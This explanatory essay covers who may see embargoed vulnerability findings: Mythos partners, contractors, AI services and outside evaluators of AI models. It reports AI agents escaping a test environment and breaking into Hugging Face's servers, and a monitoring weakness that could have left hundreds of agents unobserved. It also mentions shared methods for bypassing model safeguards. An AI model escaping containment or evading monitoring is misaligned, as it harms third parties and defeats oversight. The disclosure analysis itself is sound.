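On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a group of outside organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find flaws themselves for defensive security work. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company had no safeguards strong enough for a public release. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

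The partners could scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers only vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovers, so the partners' agreements with the company had to specify what partners could do with the vulnerabilities they found.

#### The original restriction

At the launch, Anthropic said that partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able", and that it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The partners' agreements also contained confidentiality terms, which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, described as a non-disclosure agreement that prevented partners from sharing any information about critical vulnerabilities with other organisations. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that there had ever been "a specific Glasswing NDA", according to the Reuters report *Anthropic to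 let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). The spokesperson said that the partners had asked for confidentiality and that Anthropic had included it in their agreements.

A confidentiality clause in a service agreement can bind a company as firmly as a separate contract, so the agreement's name makes little difference. It is harder to establish how much the clause prohibited, because neither side quoted the contract. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners had to keep findings within the programme and pass them to Anthropic. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes the later revision as the first formal chance for JPMorganChase to share vulnerabilities with smaller banks. But Quartz reported that larger banks with access to Mythos were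 already passing findings to community and regional banks. Perhaps the larger banks gave informal warnings, or the agreements allowed more than their critics thought.

The best argument for the restriction is that the partners might not have taken part without it. Babu reports that they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Even knowing that a company was a member could help an attacker, because membership suggested that the company had newly discovered flaws it had not yet fixed.

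According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had discovered were still unpatched on the day of the launch. In its first progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws in open-source software to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Sharing the findings more widely at that point would have told more people about flaws that nobody could repair for weeks.

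#### The case for wider sharing

Gottheimer made the opposing argument in a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which his office reproduced in a press release, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He wanted a large hospital or utility that uses Mythos to find a flaw, for example, to be free to warn smaller organisations in the same industry. These often depend on similar software, but may never get access to the model or be able to afford it. He urged OpenAI to give the same freedom to members of Trusted Access for Cyber, which provides vetted security researchers with the company's most capable models for defensive work.

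The strength of this argument depends on what the smaller hospital can do. If it can disconnect the vulnerable machine or block a particular kind of connection, an early warning could protect its patients. If it can only wait for the vendor's patch, the warning protects nobody and adds another possible leak. Gottheimer recognised part of this problem and asked for "an appropriate vetting process", but vetting establishes whether a recipient is trustworthy, not whether it needs to know.

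Anthropic also had a practical reason to relax the terms. A partner with hundreds of possible flaws may need outside help to determine which are real and which are urgent, and Anthropic told Reuters that it supported sharing findings with other companies for this purpose. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* adds that Anthropic could have become a bottleneck if every disclosure had to go through it.

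Keeping the findings secret also depended on controlling access to the model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The report gives no sign that the group saw any partner's findings. But people with the model could search for the same flaws, and the partners' silence would then benefit only the attackers, by keeping both their rivals and smaller organisations unaware of the flaws.

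#### The May revision

On 18 May, Anthropic publicly confirmed that it had changed the terms. Partners could now generally say they belonged to Glasswing, and they could share findings, best practices, tools and code from the programme "at their own discretion". According to Babu, partners could share these with open-source maintainers, other companies' security staff, industry groups, regulators and other public authorities, journalists and the general public. All sharing had to follow responsible disclosure norms.

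Gottheimer's letter probably did not cause the change, although he credited it in a press release. He released the letter on 18 May, the day of Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic had started telling partners about the change the week before. Other people had also criticised the restriction, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* attributes the change to wider concern that a few large companies were holding information that others needed. Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured.

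The new terms went well beyond Gottheimer's request. He had asked for sharing with known and trusted organisations, including government agencies, after vetting. Anthropic let partners share findings with journalists and the public, and announced no vetting process. Telling the public makes good sense once a flaw has a patch, because users need to know to install it, but journalists rarely need the technical details of an unpatched flaw for their work.

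Some partners had useful information that other companies could learn from without receiving any unpatched vulnerabilities. On the day of the announcement, Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, published an account of its tests. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, explained that the model could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and invited other security teams to compare notes.

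Anthropic remained more cautious about what it published itself. Four days after the revision, it said it would withhold full details of partners' findings until users had widely installed the patches, and in the meantime it gave totals and selected examples. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking people to trust it. His objection is fair when applied to Anthropic's claims about its model, because outsiders couldn't check them. But people don't need to see an unpatched flaw just because they want to check a company's claims, and Anthropic could answer much of the objection by publishing the details later.

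Direct access to the model also grew. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a small hospital would affect far fewer, so the hospital still depended on a partner choosing to warn it. In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals access to its most capable models.

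#### What "responsible disclosure" leaves open

Partners must follow responsible disclosure, but this condition is less strict than it sounds because Anthropic's statement to Reuters didn't define the term. The Next Web offers its own sensible interpretation, that partners must allow a reasonable time for patching and limit details that attackers could use. Partners also have no single industry standard to follow, as the three developers' policies show.

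Suppose a partner bank uses Mythos to find a serious flaw in payment software that hundreds of banks run. If it followed Project Zero's practice, it would tell only the software's vendor. Under a policy like OpenAI's, it could also inform CISA without the vendor's consent. If it followed Gottheimer's example, it would warn smaller banks as well. The bank could reasonably call any of these responsible disclosure, although anywhere from one security team to several hundred would learn of the flaw.

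The bank would also have to choose how much to reveal. A smaller bank might need only an instruction to turn off one feature, but its security staff might ask for the proof of concept to test their own systems. The revised terms, as Anthropic described them, don't specify which items a partner should hold back, whether the vendor must be told first, or whether a recipient may pass the finding on. The partner could add a TLP label to show whether the recipient may share the finding, but Anthropic didn't say that it must.

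Finally, the bank could choose to tell only the vendor, even if it knew that a smaller bank was exposed and could protect itself if warned. The revision lifted a ban on sharing but did not require organisations to share. The Next Web notes that organisations in the programme still learn of flaws before those outside it, and under the new terms they also choose which outsiders to tell.

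## Should consultants, contractors and outside AI services have access?

A company that holds an embargoed finding may need to hire a contractor to test the patch or use an AI service to help write it. The Traffic Light Protocol counts only formal members as part of an organisation, but a contractor may work beside the security team for years and follow all its rules without becoming a formal member. Read strictly, TLP:AMBER+STRICT could exclude the person best able to test the patch because they are paid as a contractor.

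A consultant may also have a conflict of interest. Suppose she advises two banks that run the same payment software, and the first shows her an unpublished flaw in it because she needs to know about it for her work there. She will still know about the flaw when she works for the second bank, which also pays her to keep its systems safe, but she isn't allowed to warn it.

### The firms that check Anthropic's findings

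Anthropic routinely gives findings to outsiders before the maintainer hears of them. According to its dashboard, Anthropic passes findings to one of six external security research firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges whether it is real and how serious, and writes the report for the maintainer. Calif did much the same for the OpenSSL flaw.

A one-line summary isn't enough to reproduce a flaw, so the firm needs most of what Anthropic puts in the hashed file for each finding, including the exact code version and the location of the error.

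Sending each finding to a single firm adds only one organisation to those allowed to see it. But by November 2026 the six firms had reviewed an average of more than 1,000 findings each, so a break-in at one could expose many unpatched flaws at once.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may sometimes misjudge a finding. The reviewed findings also probably weren't typical. Echo, a software security company, warned that an earlier figure of 90.8% may describe only the best candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

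VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, doubted a later figure of 91.4% because Anthropic's ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a duplicate can be a real flaw and Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when replacing it with an edited version.

A better reason to give the firms access is that they can check how severe the findings are. In May, Anthropic reported that the firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers rejected 165 as false alarms and judged another 493 to be real but less serious. Without this review, maintainers who were already asking Anthropic to slow down would have had to identify these themselves.

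An outside check can't replace the maintainer's own. The model rated one flaw in MinIO, a data storage program, as critical. According to Help Net Security, an outside firm lowered the rating to high, and MinIO's developers lowered it again to medium because an attacker would already need powerful credentials. Some maintainers ask Anthropic for unchecked findings, which is reasonable for a project with enough staff. One fewer party then sees the findings, but the maintainers have to do all the sorting.

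Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't mention the firms, so a maintainer can't tell from it whether the firms may use a finding in work for other clients. The firms' contracts may settle this.

### The Rocky Linux application

CIQ is a software company and the main sponsor, though not the owner, of Rocky Linux, a free system built to match Red Hat's commercial one. On 1 October 2023 Solar Designer, who had recently joined the Rocky Linux project, applied for its security team to join linux-distros. He defined the team as CIQ employees, contractors, subcontractors and Rocky Linux contributors "trusted and tasked with producing security updates". This definition includes people based on their task, whatever their employment contract.

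The list's policy leaves room for such a team, since Openwall doesn't require the people who help with a fix to be employees.

Nobody in the discussion objected to the subcontractors. Neal Gompa, who worked on Fedora and other community Linux systems, opposed Solar Designer's application for other reasons. He thought Rocky Linux didn't qualify because it had publicly committed to rebuilding Red Hat's system. He also argued that promptly republishing Red Hat's updates didn't show that the team could write its own, and that some of the updates had been late. He respected Solar Designer but didn't think his presence was enough to qualify the team.

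Solar Designer agreed that a pure rebuild wouldn't qualify. But CIQ also maintained older versions of Rocky Linux for paying customers, and volunteers in the project's special interest groups produced additional packages. The team would have to write security fixes for both. CIQ's record on the older versions was private, so outsiders couldn't check it. Solar Designer conceded that the application barely met the criteria on past performance and rebuilding.

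Gompa's remaining objection was that special interest groups work in the open and "cannot keep anything secret", so they shouldn't count towards membership. Solar Designer replied that such groups couldn't join on their own, but a security team could prepare a fix privately and give it to them on the agreed date.

Solar Designer thought Red Hat already did this for Fedora, the community system it supports. Earlier that month, researchers had published a flaw in glibc, a library that most Linux programs depend on. A Red Hat employee opened Fedora's public record of the flaw 12 minutes after the agreed publication time, and Fedora had a repaired package about three hours later. Morten Linderud of Arch Linux added that Debian, Arch and Gentoo were all community projects on the list, and that Gentoo had a written disclosure agreement with the volunteers who maintained its packages.

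Vegard Nossum of Oracle, an existing member, supported Solar Designer's application. On 17 October Solar Designer admitted the team, after publishing a summary of each objection and his reply. Only the security team would receive findings, and it could not pass them to CIQ's customers or the wider Rocky Linux community.

The case is a useful precedent for defining a team by its work, but it is poor evidence that subcontractors keep secrets, because nobody discussed whether they did.

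### When the outsider has other loyalties

An organisation has the strongest reason to give outsiders access when it lacks the staff to do the work itself. Anthropic already has a backlog of unreported bugs, and excluding outside firms would make maintainers wait even longer to hear about them. Outsiders can also save time, since a contractor who already knows the code may test a patch in hours.

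The main objection to giving outsiders access is that they have obligations to someone else, but employees can also have divided loyalties. Jeremy Stanley, who helps manage vulnerabilities for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote in the discussion of Solar Designer's application that early leaks had come from developers who worked for a Linux producer and felt pressure to tell their managers or their employer's security group. He considered these developers a greater risk than volunteers.

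Stanley gave no count of these leaks, and his account covers one community. But it is direct evidence that employment doesn't prove reliability, because the pressure to break the embargo came from the employer. The October 2026 embargo on flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, doesn't show that consultants are unreliable recipients, because the self-employed consultant who posted the flaws' identifiers was never authorised to receive the embargoed information.

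An outsider might also use the knowledge for another client. Solar Designer faced a version of this problem with the glibc flaw. He knew about it through the linux-distros list, which he ran, but he was also working on Rocky Linux, which had not yet joined the list. He asked Qualys, the security company that had reported the flaw, for permission to release a temporary defence through one of Rocky Linux's special interest groups. Qualys agreed, and he published the defence on 3 October, the day the flaw became public. A Rocky Linux user in the discussion recalled installing the ordinary fix late on 5 October.

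The consultant who works for two banks could follow his example and ask the source before helping the second. If the source refused, she would have to keep quiet and could not install an unexplained fix at the second bank.

A large consultancy can reduce the conflict by keeping its client teams apart, so that the analysts who see the finding don't advise the other bank. A self-employed consultant can't do this, but she can disclose the conflict before she receives the report so that the source can choose someone else.

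Onward sharing is easier to control. A company that sends a finding to "our security consultants" may not know whether two people or fifty will read it, so it should name the individuals. Openwall also prefers that anyone informed by a subscriber get a subscriber's approval before telling anyone else, even a teammate who needs to know. A security firm could apply the same rule to the analysts who reproduce a flaw.

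Returning or deleting the material afterwards is a more limited safeguard, because an analyst will remember the flaw. But it protects against later theft of the files, a serious concern for a firm that has reviewed a thousand findings. Openwall requires neither separate client teams nor deletion, but its embargoes are short. Anthropic allows maintainers up to 90 days for reports sent before January 2027, so the firms it uses have more reason to adopt both safeguards.

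A contractor with one client and a defined task has as good a claim to see a finding as an employee doing the same job. The source should ask whether anyone without a conflict could do the work in time if a consultant has conflicting clients.

### Does an AI service become a recipient?

A maintainer who pastes an embargoed report into an AI service sends it to the company that runs the service. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the oss-security mailing list on 28 April, Stanley (2026) asked what this meant for embargoes. Maintainers of his projects were using AI tools to write fixes and advisories. He worried that providers would train their models on the reports, which could help other users find the same flaws. His first inclination was that nobody should use AI to work on an embargoed flaw.

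The next day Stanley explained why a ban would be difficult. The volume of reports was overwhelming his projects' private process and causing more accidental leaks. Developers had turned to public AI services to keep up, and many now relied on them so heavily that they resisted being told to stop. He considered making some reports public immediately so that more people could help.

#### Training and data terms

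The risk from training depends partly on how long the embargo lasts. Colleagues told Stanley that new data took about six months to reach a public model, while his projects kept findings private for at most 90 days. Dahlman (2026), replying in the same discussion, thought training took far longer than the 14 days allowed on linux-distros. He doubted training was the main concern even for a 90-day embargo.

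These were informal estimates, and Stanley wasn't confident that the delay would last or be the same for every service. OpenAI's policy permits embargoes with no fixed end, which could also outlast the delay.

Providers' terms vary by account type. According to Dahlman, most providers collected training data from non-enterprise users unless they opted out. Stanley had heard that under some enterprise licences, the provider promised not to let a model learn from a customer's prompts, or not to let that knowledge reach other customers. He added that a customer still had to decide whether to trust the provider's honesty and competence.

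A provider that promises not to train on a report might still store it, and some of its staff might be able to read it. Before using a service, a maintainer therefore needs to know how long the provider keeps the text and who has access to it, under the terms of that particular account.

#### The tool and the company behind it

If an AI service's provider can read or keep the report, it makes sense to count the company as a recipient, even if the service is arguably just a tool, like a text editor, and no employee ever looks at the report. A model that helps write the patch contributes to a task that justifies access, and Fraunhofer's definition of need to know extends to software, but the provider's staff have no part in the repair.

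The linux-distros rules support a similar conclusion, although they don't mention AI. Openwall encrypts the body of each message separately for each subscriber, so the companies that carry the email can't read it. Pasting a decrypted report into an online service gives another company the text that the encryption protected. An outside provider isn't on the operating system's team and hasn't accepted the list's terms, so the cautious reading is that the subscriber needs the reporter's explicit approval to share the report with it.

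If a researcher used an online AI service to find the flaw, the company that runs it received at least some of the details before the maintainer did. Using the same service to work on the patch might add little risk, but using a different one would give the details to another company.

A maintainer can also share a report without meaning to. Some AI coding tools read files on the user's computer as they work, and Dahlman considered these tools probably riskier than training. He quoted a statement from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that its agent could read files without asking unless the user had listed them as restricted. A maintainer who avoids pasting a report may therefore still expose it by leaving it where such a tool can read it.

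Running a model entirely on the maintainer's own computer avoids sharing the finding with an AI provider, as long as the software around it doesn't send the text elsewhere. That model may be less capable, and a volunteer may not have suitable hardware. If an online service would produce a sound patch a week sooner, the shorter embargo could justify the extra recipient. The maintainer could put that choice to the reporter. The maintainer could also often ask the service about a small piece of code without mentioning a flaw.

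Rather than a ban, Stanley eventually settled on continuing to remind colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with shared AI services when working on embargoed flaws. That may be realistic for an overworked project, but it doesn't specify which services or accounts are acceptable.

Using an outside AI service carries an added risk when the flaw is in an AI model, because the company running the service may compete with the affected model's developer or have the same weakness in its own model. Someone who pastes in a report for help with the wording could reveal the flaw to that company before the people handling the case have decided whether to do so.

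## Should third-party evaluators of AI models have access?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. The flaws discussed here are in AI systems themselves, not flaws that an AI system has found in other software. An evaluator that finds a flaw already has the details, so an access rule can only limit whom it tells. If someone else finds the flaw, the evaluator would be a new recipient and should be able to explain what it would do with the details.

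Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a full 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. To verify them, they would need to know what OpenAI had changed and be able to test the system again.

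### Why "only those who can fix it" is too narrow

The simplest disclosure rule admits only people who can help write the fix. This would exclude third-party evaluators, who can't retrain or reconfigure a developer's model. CERT/CC accepts that outside experts are sometimes needed for ordinary software, and the case for including them is stronger for AI models because it is harder to tell whether a fix worked.

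*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that repairing a model may involve retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. It adds that all models of a similar type share some weaknesses, which may be impossible to remove with current technology. Somebody then has to judge whether a partial defence is good enough. An attack that fails ten times might succeed on the eleventh attempt or with slightly different wording. The team that built the defence has a reason to stop testing early, especially if testing is delaying a product launch.

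Outsiders also have difficulty checking a repair without the developer's help. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users can't easily see which version they are using. Once the developer has changed the model, an outsider can no longer reproduce the original problem. A later version may also bring the flaw back. Cattell and colleagues therefore suggest that a reporting system keep the evidence for each accepted flaw and repeat the test periodically. Whoever runs those tests needs the details for much longer than someone who writes a single patch.

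A third-party evaluator should have access to a finding only when it needs the finding for a specific task, such as checking a repair or judging a safety claim that the flaw might disprove. A group that specialises in biological risks has no need to know about a flaw in a coding agent's permissions. For a minor flaw, the developer's own testers may be adequate, and telling an outside firm would add a risk for little benefit.

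The task also determines how much the evaluator should receive. An evaluator checking a repair needs the inputs that triggered the flaw, while one assessing whether a model is safe to release might need to know only that a serious flaw exists, what it could lead to and whether the developer has fixed it. If the developer withheld even that, the evaluator could approve safeguards that the developer already knew were inadequate.

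### One flaw in three developers' models

Suppose an evaluator testing developer A's model finds a way past one of its safeguards. The same method works on developer B's model. Developer C makes a similar model, but the evaluator hasn't tested it. An insurance company, the deployer, uses B's model to answer customers' questions and has given it access to their records. B wants a second evaluator to check its fix.

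| Party | Its task | What it needs before publication | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Change its model or safeguards | The full report and the results for its own model | B's results |
| Developer B | Change its model or safeguards | The full report and the results for its own model | A's results and planned defence |
| Developer C | Find out whether its model is affected | The test, and the full report if the test succeeds | The names of A and B |
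| Insurance company | Limit the damage until B has a defence | The affected feature, the severity and a temporary precaution | The test itself |
| Second evaluator | Check B's repair | The test, and access to B's model before and after the change | A's and C's results |

Developer C is the hardest case because it can't run the test without learning how the flaw works, so it has to receive sensitive information before anyone knows whether its model is affected. C could agree to the embargo before receiving the test, as CERT/CC's Vultron protocol recommends. Alternatively, if C's model is publicly available and C's terms permit such testing, the first evaluator could run the test itself and tell C only if it finds the flaw. If it didn't, one fewer competitor would know about the weakness in the other models.

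The insurance company can act without a repaired model, for example by disconnecting the model from its customer records for a few weeks. It needs clear instructions to do this, and B is probably the best source because it knows which customers use the affected feature. But if B depends on those customers' fees, it may hesitate to tell them to switch the feature off. The evaluator should therefore ask B what it has told its deployers rather than assume they know.

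The developers would also have to agree on when to publish. If developer A finishes its fix in two weeks and announces the flaw, it exposes users of the other models. Because a complete fix may never come, the three developers should set a fixed date and reduce the risk as much as they can before then.

Developer A may object to the evaluator telling developer B anything, particularly if the evaluator found the flaw through special access to an unreleased model. A has good reason to keep its training methods and internal documents private. But B's model has the flaw whether or not A agrees to disclosure, and the evaluator may be able to demonstrate it on B's model without mentioning A. Before testing starts, the contract should settle what the evaluator may tell other developers, because A will have little reason to agree to disclosure once it knows that a rival has the same flaw.

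### Proposals for reporting flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed a system of coordinated flaw disclosure in 2024. They defined a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This covers problems such as bias as well as security weaknesses. Their design has three parts:

- The developer extends its model card, a public document describing the model, to state what the whole system is for and which known problems it can't or won't resolve within a year.
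- Software automatically checks whether a reported problem occurs.
- An independent panel decides disputes between the person reporting a flaw and the developer.

The panel couldn't fix the flaw, but it would need the report, and perhaps confidential evidence from the developer, to decide whether the flaw is real. Cattell and colleagues argue that the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide this, especially when nobody else can verify the problem. If the confidential evidence disproved the report, the panel could reject the report without a public argument. According to *FLARE-AI*, a public testing event at the DEF CON 32 security conference tried a similar process, in which participants received detailed model cards and an independent panel settled disputes.

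An independent panel can establish that one developer's model has a flaw, but other developers may still need to hear about it. FLARE-AI's designers compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and found that getting reports to these other developers was one of the main problems. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations, but the designers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wanted to tell every affected developer usually had to fill in a different form for each.

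*FLARE-AI* would replace these with one form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. The form accepts every kind of flaw, an approach informed by *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025). The reporter can download the finished report and handle it privately, or send it to a selection of developers, security agencies, coordinators and flaw databases. By default, the system keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

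When a report names a model, FLARE-AI can add the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list. This would save an evaluator a lot of work, but the reporter must still decide who needs to know. An incident database that informs the public doesn't need the details of an unfixed flaw, so a careful reporter would remove it from the list until the embargo ended. FLARE-AI's designers have tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster responses.

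### Who is inside the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include the largest American AI developers. In March 2025, its member companies signed an agreement to voluntarily share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI. The vulnerabilities include methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

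The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, and improved safety protocols. FLARE-AI's designers found little evidence of such sharing, possibly because it happens in private. An evaluator who reports a flaw to one member therefore can't be sure whether the others will hear about it. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't find out how the agreement would be enforced because the full text wasn't public.

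In June, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR and other evaluators are not members, nor are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or most of the companies that build products on AI models. xAI and Nvidia were not on the list either, though both later signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation.

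Telling every AI company about every flaw would be reckless, and members have reasons to distrust some companies outside the Forum. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that three members have used the Forum to share information about companies that copy their models by training on the outputs. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. But if DeepSeek's model has the same flaw as a member's, its users are exposed too. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could warn DeepSeek shortly before publication, leaving less time to misuse the details.

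Unlike rival developers, evaluators sell no competing model, and those that test several companies' models are well placed to notice a shared flaw. Frontier Model Forum (2026) recognises that outside specialists, particularly in cybersecurity, can contribute knowledge that individual companies lack. The Forum's members could invite an evaluator to examine a particular flaw without giving it everything they share with each other.

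The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would admit a wider range of organisations. Members of an alliance led by Nvidia announced the plans on 4 August 2026. More than 120 organisations belong to the group behind SAFE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Under the draft, SAFE would take confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and give affected organisations "timely notification". No single vendor would control its conclusions. With so many potential participants, SAFE would need a stricter test than membership to decide who sees an unfixed flaw.

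### What evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator's access depends mostly on its contract with the developer, and terms differ considerably. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools. They may publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove certain kinds of information.

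Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level.

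OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Another assessor, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control.

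| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI removed |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Its own assessments, with limited removals that it may describe and dispute |
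| Transluce at OpenAI, December 2026 | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and selected safety tests | Results for released models, after OpenAI removes non-public information |

Restrictions on publishing are reasonable while a flaw remains unfixed. OpenAI's right to remove "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is much broader, since nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company is non-public. Anthropic's reported restrictions are narrower, covering categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. UA.News doesn't list unfixed flaws among its examples, so METR may have to decide for itself how long to withhold one.

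Transluce has some protection against excessive secrecy. It can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work essential to Apollo's own agreement.

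METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a review of four developers, stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore judge how much the removals had affected the report without seeing the confidential material.

A right to publish doesn't necessarily include a right to warn another developer privately. Transluce's announcement explains what Transluce may publish and how it can raise disagreements with OpenAI's executives and board committee, but doesn't mention competitors. If Transluce found a flaw that also affected a Google model, it might have to ask OpenAI before telling Google. For serious flaws, a better contract would let the evaluator warn other affected developers or a coordinator after a short, fixed period, as long as the warning left out the first developer's secrets.

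Some critics also consider the access too limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. This seriously limits an evaluator's ability to judge a company's overall safety, though an evaluator checking one repair may need far less access than an employee has.

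### Scrutiny and the risk of a leak

The main argument for giving evaluators access is that the public can't check a developer's claims directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to let evaluators examine the evidence and publish their reasoning. Without evaluators, people outside the company would have to take its word that a flaw was minor or that a repair worked.

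Developers worry that evaluators' staff could take confidential information to competitors. An evaluator that works with several developers is also an attractive target for attackers, since one break-in could expose flaws in all those developers' models. For example, METR's review in early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR's experience shows that this concern is realistic. In March 2026, someone stole a key that gave access to publicly available models through METR's account and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models systematically probed METR's systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database that contained some sensitive model data. An independent researcher discovered the mistake and reported it privately. METR (2026) found no indication that the attackers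 obtained any non-public data, but called both incidents near misses.

METR's security failures are a good reason to limit what an evaluator holds, although METR deserves credit for being open about them, and developers have security failures too. METR already applies a need-to-know rule among its own staff. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on a particular evaluation can see an unreleased model's responses, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, even in private conversations where everyone knows which company made it.

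Limiting who sees a finding reduces the number of people who could leak it, but a database error can expose it even if staff handle it perfectly. A developer could reduce that risk by having evaluators test a repair on the developer's own computers, which would keep the details on site. METR and Redwood worked this way at OpenAI, using company devices that stayed on the premises. But the developer then controls the equipment and may be able to watch the evaluators work, so the contract should also guarantee them a private record of their results.

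### Dismissals at OpenAI and contact with METR

Access also depends on what a developer's employees may tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, but the suspected leak apparently concerned the internal design of OpenAI's models, not an embargoed vulnerability.

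In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, to help analyse the records. Korbak, METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

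On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating a leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source for the article. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to the site.

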